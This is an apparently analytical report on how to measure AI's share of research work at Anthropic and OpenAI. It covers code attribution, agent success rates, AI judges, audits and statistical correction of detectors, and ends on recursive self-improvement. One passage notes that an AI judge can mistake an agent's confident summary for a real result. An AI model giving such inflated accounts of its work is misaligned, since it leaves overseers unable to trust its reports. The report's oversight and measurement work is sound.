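Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. Before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the unattributed lines also include automatically generated code that no person typed. If such code made up a tenth of all merged lines, Claude's 80% would be 80/90, or 89%, of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

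The claim that engineers produce eight times as much code appears with two baselines on the same page, 2021–2025 and 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so the 2021–2025 average is higher than the 2024 level. If output doubled in 2025, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be only a 6.7-fold rise over the average.

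Claude's 80% share of the code is roughly consistent with the eightfold rise in lines written since 2024. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, they would account for one line in eight, and Claude for the other 87.5%. But this agreement is not evidence about productivity, because a model that wrote needlessly long code would raise both figures. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

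### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports figures for August 2026 based on tasks instead of lines of code. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher.

On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, "leads" is level 4 and "collaborates" is level 3. Bodkin and colleagues point out that level 4 requires a person to supervise and approve the output but not to understand it. None of the work was at level 5.

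IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

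The share of work that Claude led rose from below 1% in February to 26% six months later. This may reflect a sudden change in how Anthropic works, but a share above a threshold can also rise quickly when many tasks are just below it. If half of the work were at 3.9 on a finer scale, an improvement of 0.1 would add 50 percentage points to the share that Claude leads. Publishing the share at every level would show how much work was close to the threshold.

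The result also depends on the weights. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the index weights tasks by human working time. That could mean the time a task would take without AI or the time people spend on it now. In the earlier example, where AI does one of four tasks, weighting by the time without AI gives AI a 25% share, and weighting by current time gives 3%.

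Small errors in the ratings also matter, because the published figures put at least 64% of the work at level 3. If the rating model had wrongly rated a tenth of the true level-3 work as level 4 and made no other mistakes, Claude would really have led about 19% of the work. A newer rating model might be stricter or more lenient, so Anthropic would need to re-rate old tasks whenever it changed the model.

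### What OpenAI's agents do all day

According to OpenAI's September report, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in mid-August, a figure that is easy to misread. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays make 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, counting parallel agents and the subagents they start. If three agents each spend eight hours on the same bug and a researcher discards two of the answers, OpenAI records three agent-workdays but gets one fix. Runtime therefore measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, and only indirectly what they achieve.

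The breakdown by Epoch AI's categories has a similar weakness. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and plans are short even when they are important. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, which fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities. But an agent that proposed an experiment in 500 tokens and coded it in 50,000 would also have done only about 1% of its work in planning by this measure, even if the proposal decided what the team did for a month.

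In November, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), to use the main title that the two reports share, covers agent use, researchers' time, their opinions, and output such as code and experiments. Runtime had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher. According to The Rundown AI, the agents' success rate without human intervention had also improved:

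| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, so 46% is not AI's share of all two-to-four-hour tasks. If researchers delegated half of these tasks and agents finished 46% of the delegated ones unaided, AI would have completed 23% of the total.

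Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of those checks but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). The average success rate can therefore change just because researchers delegate a different mix of tasks. If training-run checks made up 20% of the tasks and inference coding the rest, the overall success rate would be 36%. Raising the share of checks to 60% would lift it to 57% with the same agents.

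The mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so the doubling from 23% to 46% reflects some combination of better agents and better choices about which tasks to give them. Calculating the October rate with the March mix of tasks would separate the two. The higher rate for longer tasks is some evidence that the agents improved, but researchers could also have become more selective about which long tasks they assigned.

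The September report predicts that the tasks AI can't do will take up more of people's effort as automation advances. But as with time-tracking software, researchers' hours alone can't show whether AI took over the rest of the work.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative was no agents at all, this implies that six people with agents are worth about ten without, a gain of 1.7 times. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer is weak evidence of the size of the gain.

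The interviews are more informative about who has the ideas. Researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers who discussed that model credited those ideas to people. They said that the company's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Runtime and token counts would not have shown that change.

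### What an AI judge can get wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to decide which agent sessions succeeded, because there are too many for people to check them all. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. At Anthropic, a Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. By that measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

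A judge that reads the record of a session can mistake the agent's confident summary for a result. It may count silence as approval when the researcher gave up and did the work by hand. It also can't account for a bug that appears a week later. The judge can also underrate the agent's work, for example if a researcher changes the goal halfway through and the judge treats the new instruction as a correction.

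The correction for detector errors works here as well. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes but also passes 20% of failures. If such a judge reported success rates of 23% and 46%, the true rates would be

$$\frac{0.23-0.20}{0.90-0.20} \approx 4\%, \qquad \frac{0.46-0.20}{0.90-0.20} \approx 37\%$$

and the improvement would be almost ninefold instead of twofold. If the judge instead missed 30% of real successes and passed no failures, the true rates would be 33% and 66%. A laboratory therefore needs to publish both of its judge's error rates, measured separately for each period and kind of task.

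OpenAI's September success rates exclude tasks whose outcomes were unclear even to the judge. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 36 of those are successes, the published rate is 60%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. The unclear cases probably aren't a random selection, because a passing test is easier to verify than a useful analysis.

Difficulty ratings are another source of error, since OpenAI groups tasks by a classifier's estimate of how long a person would need. If a new version of the classifier gave longer estimates, some easy one-hour tasks would move into the two-to-four-hour group and raise that group's success rate.

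Anthropic tested one of its judges for bias. It asked Claude models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had led a session in an unhelpful direction. The judge, a separate Claude that could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model in April 2026 to the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply favour AI. It could still share the models' blind spots, which only people grading the same suggestions without knowing their source could find.

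### Explaining the gap with public projects

Anthropic's figure of 80% for AI-written code is almost five times the share of pull requests in public AI projects that had traces of AI use, which was 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The gap could arise because the figures measure different things (code and pull requests), because some AI use leaves no trace, and because the laboratories do use AI more.

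Using similar units narrows the gap a little. AI-assisted pull requests contained 22.5% of the lines submitted to public projects, so Anthropic's share of lines is about 3.6 times as high, not 4.8. The comparison is still uneven because the public figure includes all submitted lines in AI-assisted pull requests, even any that people wrote, whereas Anthropic counts merged lines that it can attribute to Claude.

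How much of the rest is real depends on what share of the AI-written lines in public projects carry a sign that AI wrote them. The possibilities below ignore human-written lines that the public figure wrongly credits to AI.

| Share of AI-written lines with a sign | AI share of lines in public projects | Difference from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 80% | none |
| 40% | 56% | 24 points |
| 50% | 45% | 35 points |
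| 75% | 30% | 50 points |
| 100% | 22.5% | 57.5 points |

The first row could be right, because the traces seem to have missed most AI-written code as recently as the end of 2025. So the public data alone can't rule out that AI use is as high in public projects as at Anthropic.

Other evidence makes that unlikely. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $50,000 over 21 working days. Few public projects could pay for that. Laboratory staff also use new models before anyone else. So the gap is probably partly real and partly due to missing traces, which would put public projects in the middle rows of the table.

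Running the public search on a laboratory's private repositories would help narrow the range of estimates, especially if a sample of public contributors also agreed to share their tool logs. The laboratory could publish the search's recall without revealing any code.

It is a coincidence that the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads (26%) is close to the AI share of lines in public code (22.5%). In February, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's work, while 12.9% of merged pull requests in public projects had traces of AI. This doesn't mean AI was doing more in public projects than at Anthropic, because a pull request counts if it has just one AI signature, whereas a task must reach level 4 to count as led by Claude.

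### How far to trust the companies

Both companies sell coding agents, so a high share of AI-written code is good advertising. A large speed-up is less convenient because it can trigger a company's own safety threshold or a government response. These incentives may therefore push figures for AI use up and figures for acceleration down.

Anthropic's August risk report gives some support to the second suspicion. Brinsa compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but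 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Disagreement over what a measurement means can matter as much as the measurement. Anthropic once estimated that the uplift in staff productivity would have to be about ten times what it had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research takes this to mean that people would have to work about 40 times as fast, but guesses that about five times would be enough. If so, a company whose staff really were four times as productive would already be close to doubling its pace of progress. Outsiders can't settle the question without the underlying data.

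Apart from sales, OpenAI and Anthropic have a political reason to report high figures, because evidence of rapid automation strengthens the case for a slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the weekend of the company's September report. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for a coordinated slowdown.

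Changing definitions are a more ordinary problem and don't require bad faith. OpenAI's September report counted a task as a success even if a person had intervened, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. The November figures count only unaided successes. If the success rate for these tasks was 60% under the first definition, it would be less than 30% under the second, so anyone who combined the two reports into one series could record a sharp drop that came only from the change in definition.

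Two measures of the same activity grew at different rates. Between mid-August and October, the median researcher's agent use, measured in dollars, rose fourfold from just over $600 a day, while runtime rose less than twofold. The median researcher may have been catching up with the heaviest users, or the newer models may have cost more per hour. A price cut would lower the dollar figure even if the work stayed the same.

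Still, these companies are the best available source on what happens inside them, and they have published unflattering details. OpenAI reported its researchers' complaints and the 25% success rate on inference code, and Anthropic cast doubt on its own eightfold figure. Gaps in attribution also can't explain a change as large as Anthropic's, from a few per cent of merged lines to more than 80%. Readers can place considerable trust in the direction of these figures, much less in their exact levels, and very little in comparisons between companies.

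### What an outside audit would check

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to an audit so far. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

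METR was mainly trying to measure acceleration. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The estimate was therefore quite uncertain even with access to private data. Verifying that Claude wrote 80% of the code or led 26% of the work would take a different kind of check.

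An audit of those shares would start with random samples from the company's records:

- Code: auditors would compare merged lines with the tool logs and sort the unattributed ones into human, AI and automatically generated.
- Success rates: people would grade a sample of sessions without seeing the AI judge's verdict, including the sessions it had marked as unclear.
- Task levels: auditors would interview the people who did the work, rate it independently, and recalculate the index with fixed tasks and weights.
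- Coverage: they would look for agent use outside the logs, since OpenAI says that its figures cover most but not all of it.

The samples needn't be large. With 400 sessions and a true success rate of 46%, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points. Finding out whether a problem exists at all takes an even smaller sample. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the items in a random audit would fail, checking 90 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Their calculation was for audits of researchers' understanding, but it also applies to wrongly attributed code. Auditors must draw the sample themselves, because a company could otherwise choose its most accurate records.

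Auditors should also agree on the measures and publication dates before anyone sees the results. That would stop a company from dropping a measure when it becomes embarrassing. When a definition changes, the company should publish both versions for the same months. If the company needs to keep details secret, the auditors can still state whether the redacted material would change the conclusion. METR reserved a similar right to disclose any redactions by Anthropic and whether the findings depended on the removed material.

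Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and monitor its published measures. OpenAI has also committed to embedded auditors, according to Bodkin and colleagues. If both companies let the auditors run the public signature search on private code, the auditors could report the search's recall, which is still unknown.

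## Combining the sources into one time series

Papers, code and surveys give different figures for the same quarter. Turning them into one series takes five steps:

1. Fix the unit and the population.
2. Follow a constant panel.
3. Model how each source relates to the true share, which nobody observes directly.
4. Anchor the level with audited samples.
5. Publish the uncertainty and every revision.

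### The unit and the panel

Changing the unit can break a time series, as happened with the US Census Bureau's business survey. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the survey asked until October 2025 whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which almost doubled reported use (TechInformed). The Federal Reserve (2026) notes the change under its chart of the results. A series on AI research would break in the same way if "AI-assisted" first meant that AI wrote most of a pull request and later meant that it wrote any of it.

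For code, a suitable target quantity is the share of each quarter's pull requests to public AI projects that contain any AI-written code. The maintainer of the series also needs a written rule for which projects count, and should track a fixed set of them.

The choice of projects barely affected the traceable share that Bodkin and colleagues measured, but it had a much larger effect on their measure of review. Among accounts that merge pull requests in bulk, the share of pull requests that another person had reviewed fell below 30% across all projects, but only to a median of 40% in the constant set of projects.

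A constant panel has its own bias, because it leaves out new projects. Khosravani and Mockus checked 28 projects that used the coding agent OpenHands and found that 19 had started using it within 30 days of being created. A panel of projects that existed in 2024 would miss similar projects created later. The maintainer should therefore publish the constant panel beside the full population and explain the difference between them.

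Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, use a formula that does this. If group j makes up a fraction w of the population and has an AI share p, the change in the overall share s is

$$\Delta s = \sum_j \bar w_j\,\Delta p_j + \sum_j \bar p_j\,\Delta w_j$$

where the bars are averages of the first and last periods. Suppose company projects grow from 50% to 70% of all pull requests while their AI share rises from 10% to 20%, and the AI share in volunteer projects rises from 4% to 8%. The overall share goes from 7.0% to 16.4%. Of that 9.4-point rise, 7.6 points come from greater AI use within the groups and 1.8 from the changing mix.

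### From the observed share to the true share

As with text detectors, the observed share is recall times the true share, plus false positives. If s is the observed share, π the true share, r recall and f the false-positive rate, then

$$s = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{s-f}{r-f}$$

In the public code series, f was close to zero in early 2024, when no pull request had a sign of AI. If we ignore false positives, the true share is s/r. The table shows s/r for the last three quarters under different assumptions about recall.

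| Recall | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 3.0% | 10.3% | 16.8% |
| True share if recall is always 40% | 8% | 26% | 42% |
| True share if recall is always 20% | 15% | 52% | 84% |
| True share if recall rises from 7% to 25% to 40% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

Every row fits the data perfectly. In the last row, AI use doesn't grow, and the whole increase comes from tools leaving more traces. Collecting ten times as many pull requests wouldn't help, because they would fit all three histories equally well.

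The data rule out a constant recall below 16.8%, because the true share in the last quarter would then have to exceed 100%. More generally, *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows that the observed share must lie between the false-positive rate and recall.

If recall is constant, the true share grows 5.6-fold whatever the recall is, though the rise could be 34 percentage points or 69, depending on recall. But recall can change, so we can't estimate the true share or its growth without outside information about recall.

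The true share seems unlikely to have stayed completely flat, but it could quite plausibly have grown much less than the observed share. Developers used to paste code from chatbots, which leaves no trace, and many now use agents that sign their work. If the true share rose 1.4-fold, from 30% to 42%, while recall rose from 10% to 40%, the observed share would rise 5.6-fold, from 3.0% to 16.8%, as it did.

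A common shortcut is to assume that the detector misses nothing. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) does this for arXiv papers, after measuring false positives on papers from 2020–2022. The resulting estimate is a lower bound, and it falls further below the true share as AI use grows. At a true share of 80%, missing a tenth of AI work lowers the observed share by 8 points, while wrongly flagging a tenth of human work raises it by only 2.

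False positives can still become a problem suddenly. In March 2026, Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that adds a line to commits naming its AI tool Copilot as a co-author. *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, from It's FOSS, reports that after a change in April, the editor added this line even to commits that people had written without Copilot. According to TechRadar, Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Bodkin and colleagues' list of signatures doesn't include this line, so the problem probably didn't affect their series.

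A series that counted the line could have been badly wrong. Suppose the true share is 42% and recall is 40%, with no false positives, and the editor then adds the line to a fifth of the pull requests that have no other sign of AI use. Recall rises to 52% and the false-positive rate to 20%, so the observed share roughly doubles, from 16.8% to 33.4%, with no change in AI use.

### What one audited sample per quarter adds

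To measure recall, auditors could draw a random sample of pull requests each quarter and determine whether AI wrote any of the code in each one. They would need the developers' permission to examine tool logs and editing histories. The sample would also provide an estimate of the true share of pull requests that contain AI-written code.

Suppose an audit for the second quarter of 2026 found that the true share was 42%. That would rule out the 84% in the table, but even a large, accurate audit of that quarter couldn't show whether the share two quarters earlier was 8% or 42%. An audit of 100 pull requests from the earlier quarter would, because about 8 would involve AI in one case and about 42 in the other.

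*Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (2026) corrects a classifier's results for each year using labelled examples from a 25-year window around that year, because the classifier's accuracy can vary over time. The same problem can develop faster in estimates of AI's share of research, since coding tools can change their defaults in a month. Each quarter therefore needs its own audit.

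Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining a small audited sample with a large number of automatic labels. Let W be 1 if a pull request carries a sign of AI and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the audit finds that AI was involved. With n audited pull requests, the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) becomes

$$\hat\pi = \lambda\,\bar W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - \lambda W_i\bigr)$$

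where W̄ is the share of unaudited pull requests with a sign, and λ sets how much weight the signs get. The second term measures how far off the signs were in the audited sample and corrects for it.

For example, suppose 16.8% of unaudited pull requests carry a sign. In an audit of 400 others, 42% involve AI but only 16% carry a sign. With λ = 1, the estimate is 16.8 + (42 − 16) = 42.8%. This is slightly above 42% because the audit happened to include too few signed pull requests. If the audited sample is random and λ is fixed in advance, the method is unbiased even if the signs are very poor indicators of AI involvement.

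Poor signs make the method less useful. If the true share is 42%, an audit of 400 pull requests alone has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Adding signs with 40% recall reduces this to 2.1 points, while signs with 90% recall would reduce it to 1.0, so at present the audit would provide most of the information. The standard error of a change between two quarters would be about 3 points, so a rise of less than 6 points could easily be chance. Halving that standard error would take about 1,600 audited pull requests per quarter. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the sample size, and warns that treating automatic labels as the truth leads people to choose samples that are too small.

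Measuring recall alone, on pull requests already known to involve AI, takes less work. If 40 of 100 such pull requests carried a sign of AI use, the estimate of the true share would again be 42%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 53%. The published interval for the observed share, 14.8% to 18.7%, is much narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty about recall.

The known examples used to test a detector also have to be unrelated to its training data. Visokay and colleagues found that one of their detectors detected 90% of English AI text when they included data related to its training set, but 72.5% when they excluded it. Using the higher figure would have made their estimates of AI use about 20% too low.

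Refusals could be a bigger problem than sample size. If a fifth of the sampled developers refused and 42% of the remaining pull requests involved AI, the true share could be from 34% to 54%. The auditors should report this range and try to learn why people refused, since developers who hide their AI use may be the least willing to share logs.

### A model with a hidden true share

Audits are expensive, so it makes sense to get as much information as possible from the other sources. In a hidden-state model, the true share is an unseen quantity that changes over time, and each source is an imperfect measurement of it.

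Visokay and colleagues built a model of this kind for web pages. They ran a detector on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026 and a second detector on the English ones. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors flagged human text. This check was essential because the main detector, which they had set to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks, flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. After correcting for these errors and for missed AI text, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

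For AI research, a simple version could use text, code and survey data. Let y be the reading from source k in quarter t, and let c be the ratio of that reading to the true share:

$$\log y_{k,t} = \log \pi_t + \log c_{k,t} + e_{k,t}$$

For code signatures, c is recall. For a survey, c can be more than 1, because people may overstate how much AI does. The last term, e, is chance error. The model estimates the path of π that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the less noisy ones.

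This requires several assumptions:

- All the sources respond to the same true share.
- Each source's c stays constant or changes slowly.
- The true share itself changes fairly smoothly.
- The sources' errors are unrelated.

The first assumption is doubtful, since a paper's wording and its code can have very different AI shares. The second brings back the problem with recall, because doubling every value of π and halving every value of c leaves the model's fit unchanged. We can only choose between the two versions with an audit or an assumption about c.

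Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that their model can separate a change in recall from a change in AI use only through its prior, the range of values they considered plausible in advance. They allowed recall to shift once after 2021. For a detector that started at 72.5%, the prior gives a 95% probability that the new recall is between about 62% and 81%. But a new language model can change recall far more. For example, the Pangram detector recognised only 34% of abstracts that GPT 5.4 had rewritten. A fall from 96% to 34% would be about 15 standard deviations on the scale Visokay and colleagues used. Their interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore depends heavily on recall having stayed close to its benchmark value.

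### When every source is wrong in the same way

Averaging several sources reduces errors only if the errors are at least partly independent. A popular new AI model could cause all the sources to undercount AI's work at once. Its prose might be harder to recognise as AI-written, and its coding tool might not sign commits. It might also need so little supervision that researchers forget to count some of its work in a survey. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the true share rises from 40% to 50%.

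| Source | Ratio to true share, before and after | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.75, then 0.50 | 30% | 25% |
| Code | 0.40, then 0.27 | 16% | 13.5% |
| Survey | 0.90, then 0.60 | 36% | 30% |

All three readings fall by about a sixth, although AI is doing a quarter more of the work. The model's estimate would also fall, and its uncertainty would be small because the sources match so closely.

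Even a partial overlap in errors limits the benefit of adding sources. If n readings each have a standard error σ and their errors have a correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If three readings each have a standard error of 6 points, their simple average has a standard error of 3.5 points when their errors are independent and 4.9 points when they have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more equally accurate sources could not bring the standard error below 4.2 points.

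Visokay and colleagues tested whether their two detectors made the same errors. On human text, the detectors made false positives independently. Both flagged 5,278 pages, compared with the 5,422 expected by chance. But they tended to miss the same AI text, with a correlation of 0.27 on one benchmark. The researchers left out a third detector, from the makers of their main one, because its errors overlapped too much with the main detector's for it to count as independent evidence. It missed 36% of the AI texts that the main detector had missed but only 4% of those that it had caught.

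Anyone combining sources on AI research should run the same test on the audited sample, checking whether the other sources are also more likely to miss AI work that one source misses. The model can also allow for a sudden change in every source's c when a major AI model comes out. That would widen the uncertainty interval until the next audit, so an extra audit soon after each release would be sensible.

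### Publishing and revising the figures

Each release should include the raw readings, the corrected estimate and an interval that covers uncertainty about recall. It should also show how the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions, as in the table of recall values. A reader who disagrees with the chosen recall can then use a different one.

The maintainer has to choose how long to wait for late data. Bodkin and colleagues found that more than 97% of the reviews, comments and merges in their data happened within eight weeks of a pull request's creation. Publishing eight weeks after the end of each quarter would therefore include almost all of them.

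The series will need later corrections. Khosravani and Mockus, for example, initially missed more than 300,000 Replit commits because one search pattern was incomplete. They published a list of six corrections to their methods. They also checked that a change of data system hadn't affected their results, by using the new system to recount one agent's commits from an earlier snapshot. The new system's estimate, based on a sample, was 218,592, and the old system's count of 215,998 was within the margin of error. A public series should keep every old version available, with the date and reason for each revision, so that people can see what the estimate was when someone relied on it.

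### One index or several series

A single index would be easier to follow and to use in a rule. It would also make selective quotation harder, because a company couldn't pick whichever series suited it. And it would cause fewer false alarms. If each of four independent series has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, the chance of at least one is 19%. A stricter threshold for each series would fix this, but would also make real changes harder to detect.

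The main objection to an index is that someone has to choose the weights, and they can hide the most important changes. Suppose the index weights each activity by the hours it used to take:

| Activity | Weight | AI share at first | If AI does more coding | If AI chooses more directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Coding | 50% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Experiments | 35% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
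| Choice of direction | 5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Index | | 38% | 41% | 41% |

The index rises by three points whether AI does slightly more coding or goes from making none of the decisions about what to study to making most of them. Giving those decisions a larger weight would make the index more sensitive to them, but there is no objective way to choose the weight.

An index can also hide worrying combinations of trends. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-generated work rose.

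Separate series are better for the main results. The hidden-state model is also easier to defend within one activity, such as coding, because signatures, code classifiers and tool logs can all measure AI's share of code. The survey can connect the four series if it asks about each activity separately.

The series for experiments and choice of direction need records from inside laboratories. For experiments, Chan and colleagues suggest checking data analyses and the logs from monitoring training runs for defects, and auditors could examine random samples of both. For choice of direction, they propose adding a short survey to the approval process for major decisions, such as starting a training run. The survey would cover whether AI had proposed the options, provided analysis or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes.

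If readers still want one number, the maintainer can publish an index beside the four series, with fixed weights and a tool for trying other weights. Until laboratories provide data on experiments and choice of research direction, the index would cover only writing and coding, and its name should make that clear.

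## Judging whether the series could give early warning

Governments and laboratories want the series mainly for early warning. To be useful for that, it has to change while there is still time to act, and in response to faster research rather than wider use of AI tools. Someone also has to decide in advance what to do when the series gives a warning. Otherwise people would only argue about what a worrying figure means.

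It is hard to distinguish acceleration from adoption with any measure of AI share. Suppose 30% of developers use a coding agent that writes 40% of their code, so AI's share is 12%. The share rises to 24% if the number of users doubles, or if the same users have the agent write 80% of their code. The second change suggests that the tool has improved, though a better tool doesn't prove that research is going faster. Publishing the share among established users alongside the total would at least distinguish the two cases.

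### From AI share to speed

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, relates AI's share of the work to the speed of the whole: the part that nobody speeds up limits the total. If AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it k times as fast, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

This is the speed-up formula used earlier for survey answers, with AI's own working time in place of the time people spend on supervision. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20% would limit the speed-up to 5 times.

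| AI share of the former hours | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Ceiling with unlimited AI speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Small errors in the share matter most when the share is close to 100%. If an audit of 400 randomly chosen pieces of work found a share of 50%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which puts the ceiling between 1.8 and 2.2. If the same audit found 90%, the margin would be only three points, but the ceiling could be from 7.7 to 14.3.

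AI's share can also stay constant while research accelerates. If the share stays at 95% while AI goes from ten times as fast as people to a hundred times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 6.9 to 16.8.

The lower part of the curve is more useful for early warning. By this formula, research can't run twice as fast until AI has taken over at least half of the hours researchers used to spend, so a series that tracked AI's share of those hours could show a doubling approaching. Shares of text and code can't go into the formula directly. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, an AI that wrote 80% of the code would have taken over roughly 40% of the work, and research could run at most about 1.7 times as fast.

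Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Kwa applies this assumption in a note on Anthropic's code. If research needs coding and other work in fixed amounts, and the other work takes half the time, then faster coding can at most double the output of code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise, which under the same assumption would require coding to have taken at least seven eighths of the time beforehand. That seems implausible, so either staff now use code where they once did something else, in which case the twofold limit is too low, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

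### How old the newest figure is

Bodkin and colleagues' data on public AI projects end in June 2026, and their paper appeared in early October, a little over three months later. In a November 2026 report on AI's research abilities, METR estimated that the length of the mostly software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. With a delay of 3.3 months, that length had grown by a factor of

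$$2^{3.3/3.6} \approx 1.9$$

before anyone outside the team could read the June figure.

The real delay is longer, because a quarterly figure is an average over three months. The second quarter's midpoint was in mid-May, 4.7 months before publication, which is long enough for task length to grow 2.5-fold. If the next quarter's figure takes as long to publish, readers will have nothing newer until January. By then, task length will have grown 3.4-fold since the end of June, more than six months earlier.

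Publication delay matters more as AI's share of the work grows, because under Amdahl's law each additional percentage point raises the maximum speedup by more than the last. The share of Anthropic's work that Claude led rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August. If a series of former hours rose that fast, a reading of 75% would be about 14 points too low on the day it was published. It would imply a maximum speedup of 4 times, when the true maximum would be about 9 times.

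Some of this delay is avoidable. A program can count signatures every night, and the eight-week wait for merges doesn't apply to submitted pull requests, so a provisional monthly count could appear within days. It would be less reliable than the later figure, because an audit would still need to correct for AI work that carries no signature.

### When feedback compounds

A rising AI share matters most if it leads to a "self-sustaining acceleration". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for such an acceleration. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

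Their basic model is a loop. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so the same hardware yields a better model, which then helps to find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

$$\rho \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

Here ρ is the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. The second term, ε_R, is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and ε_C is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

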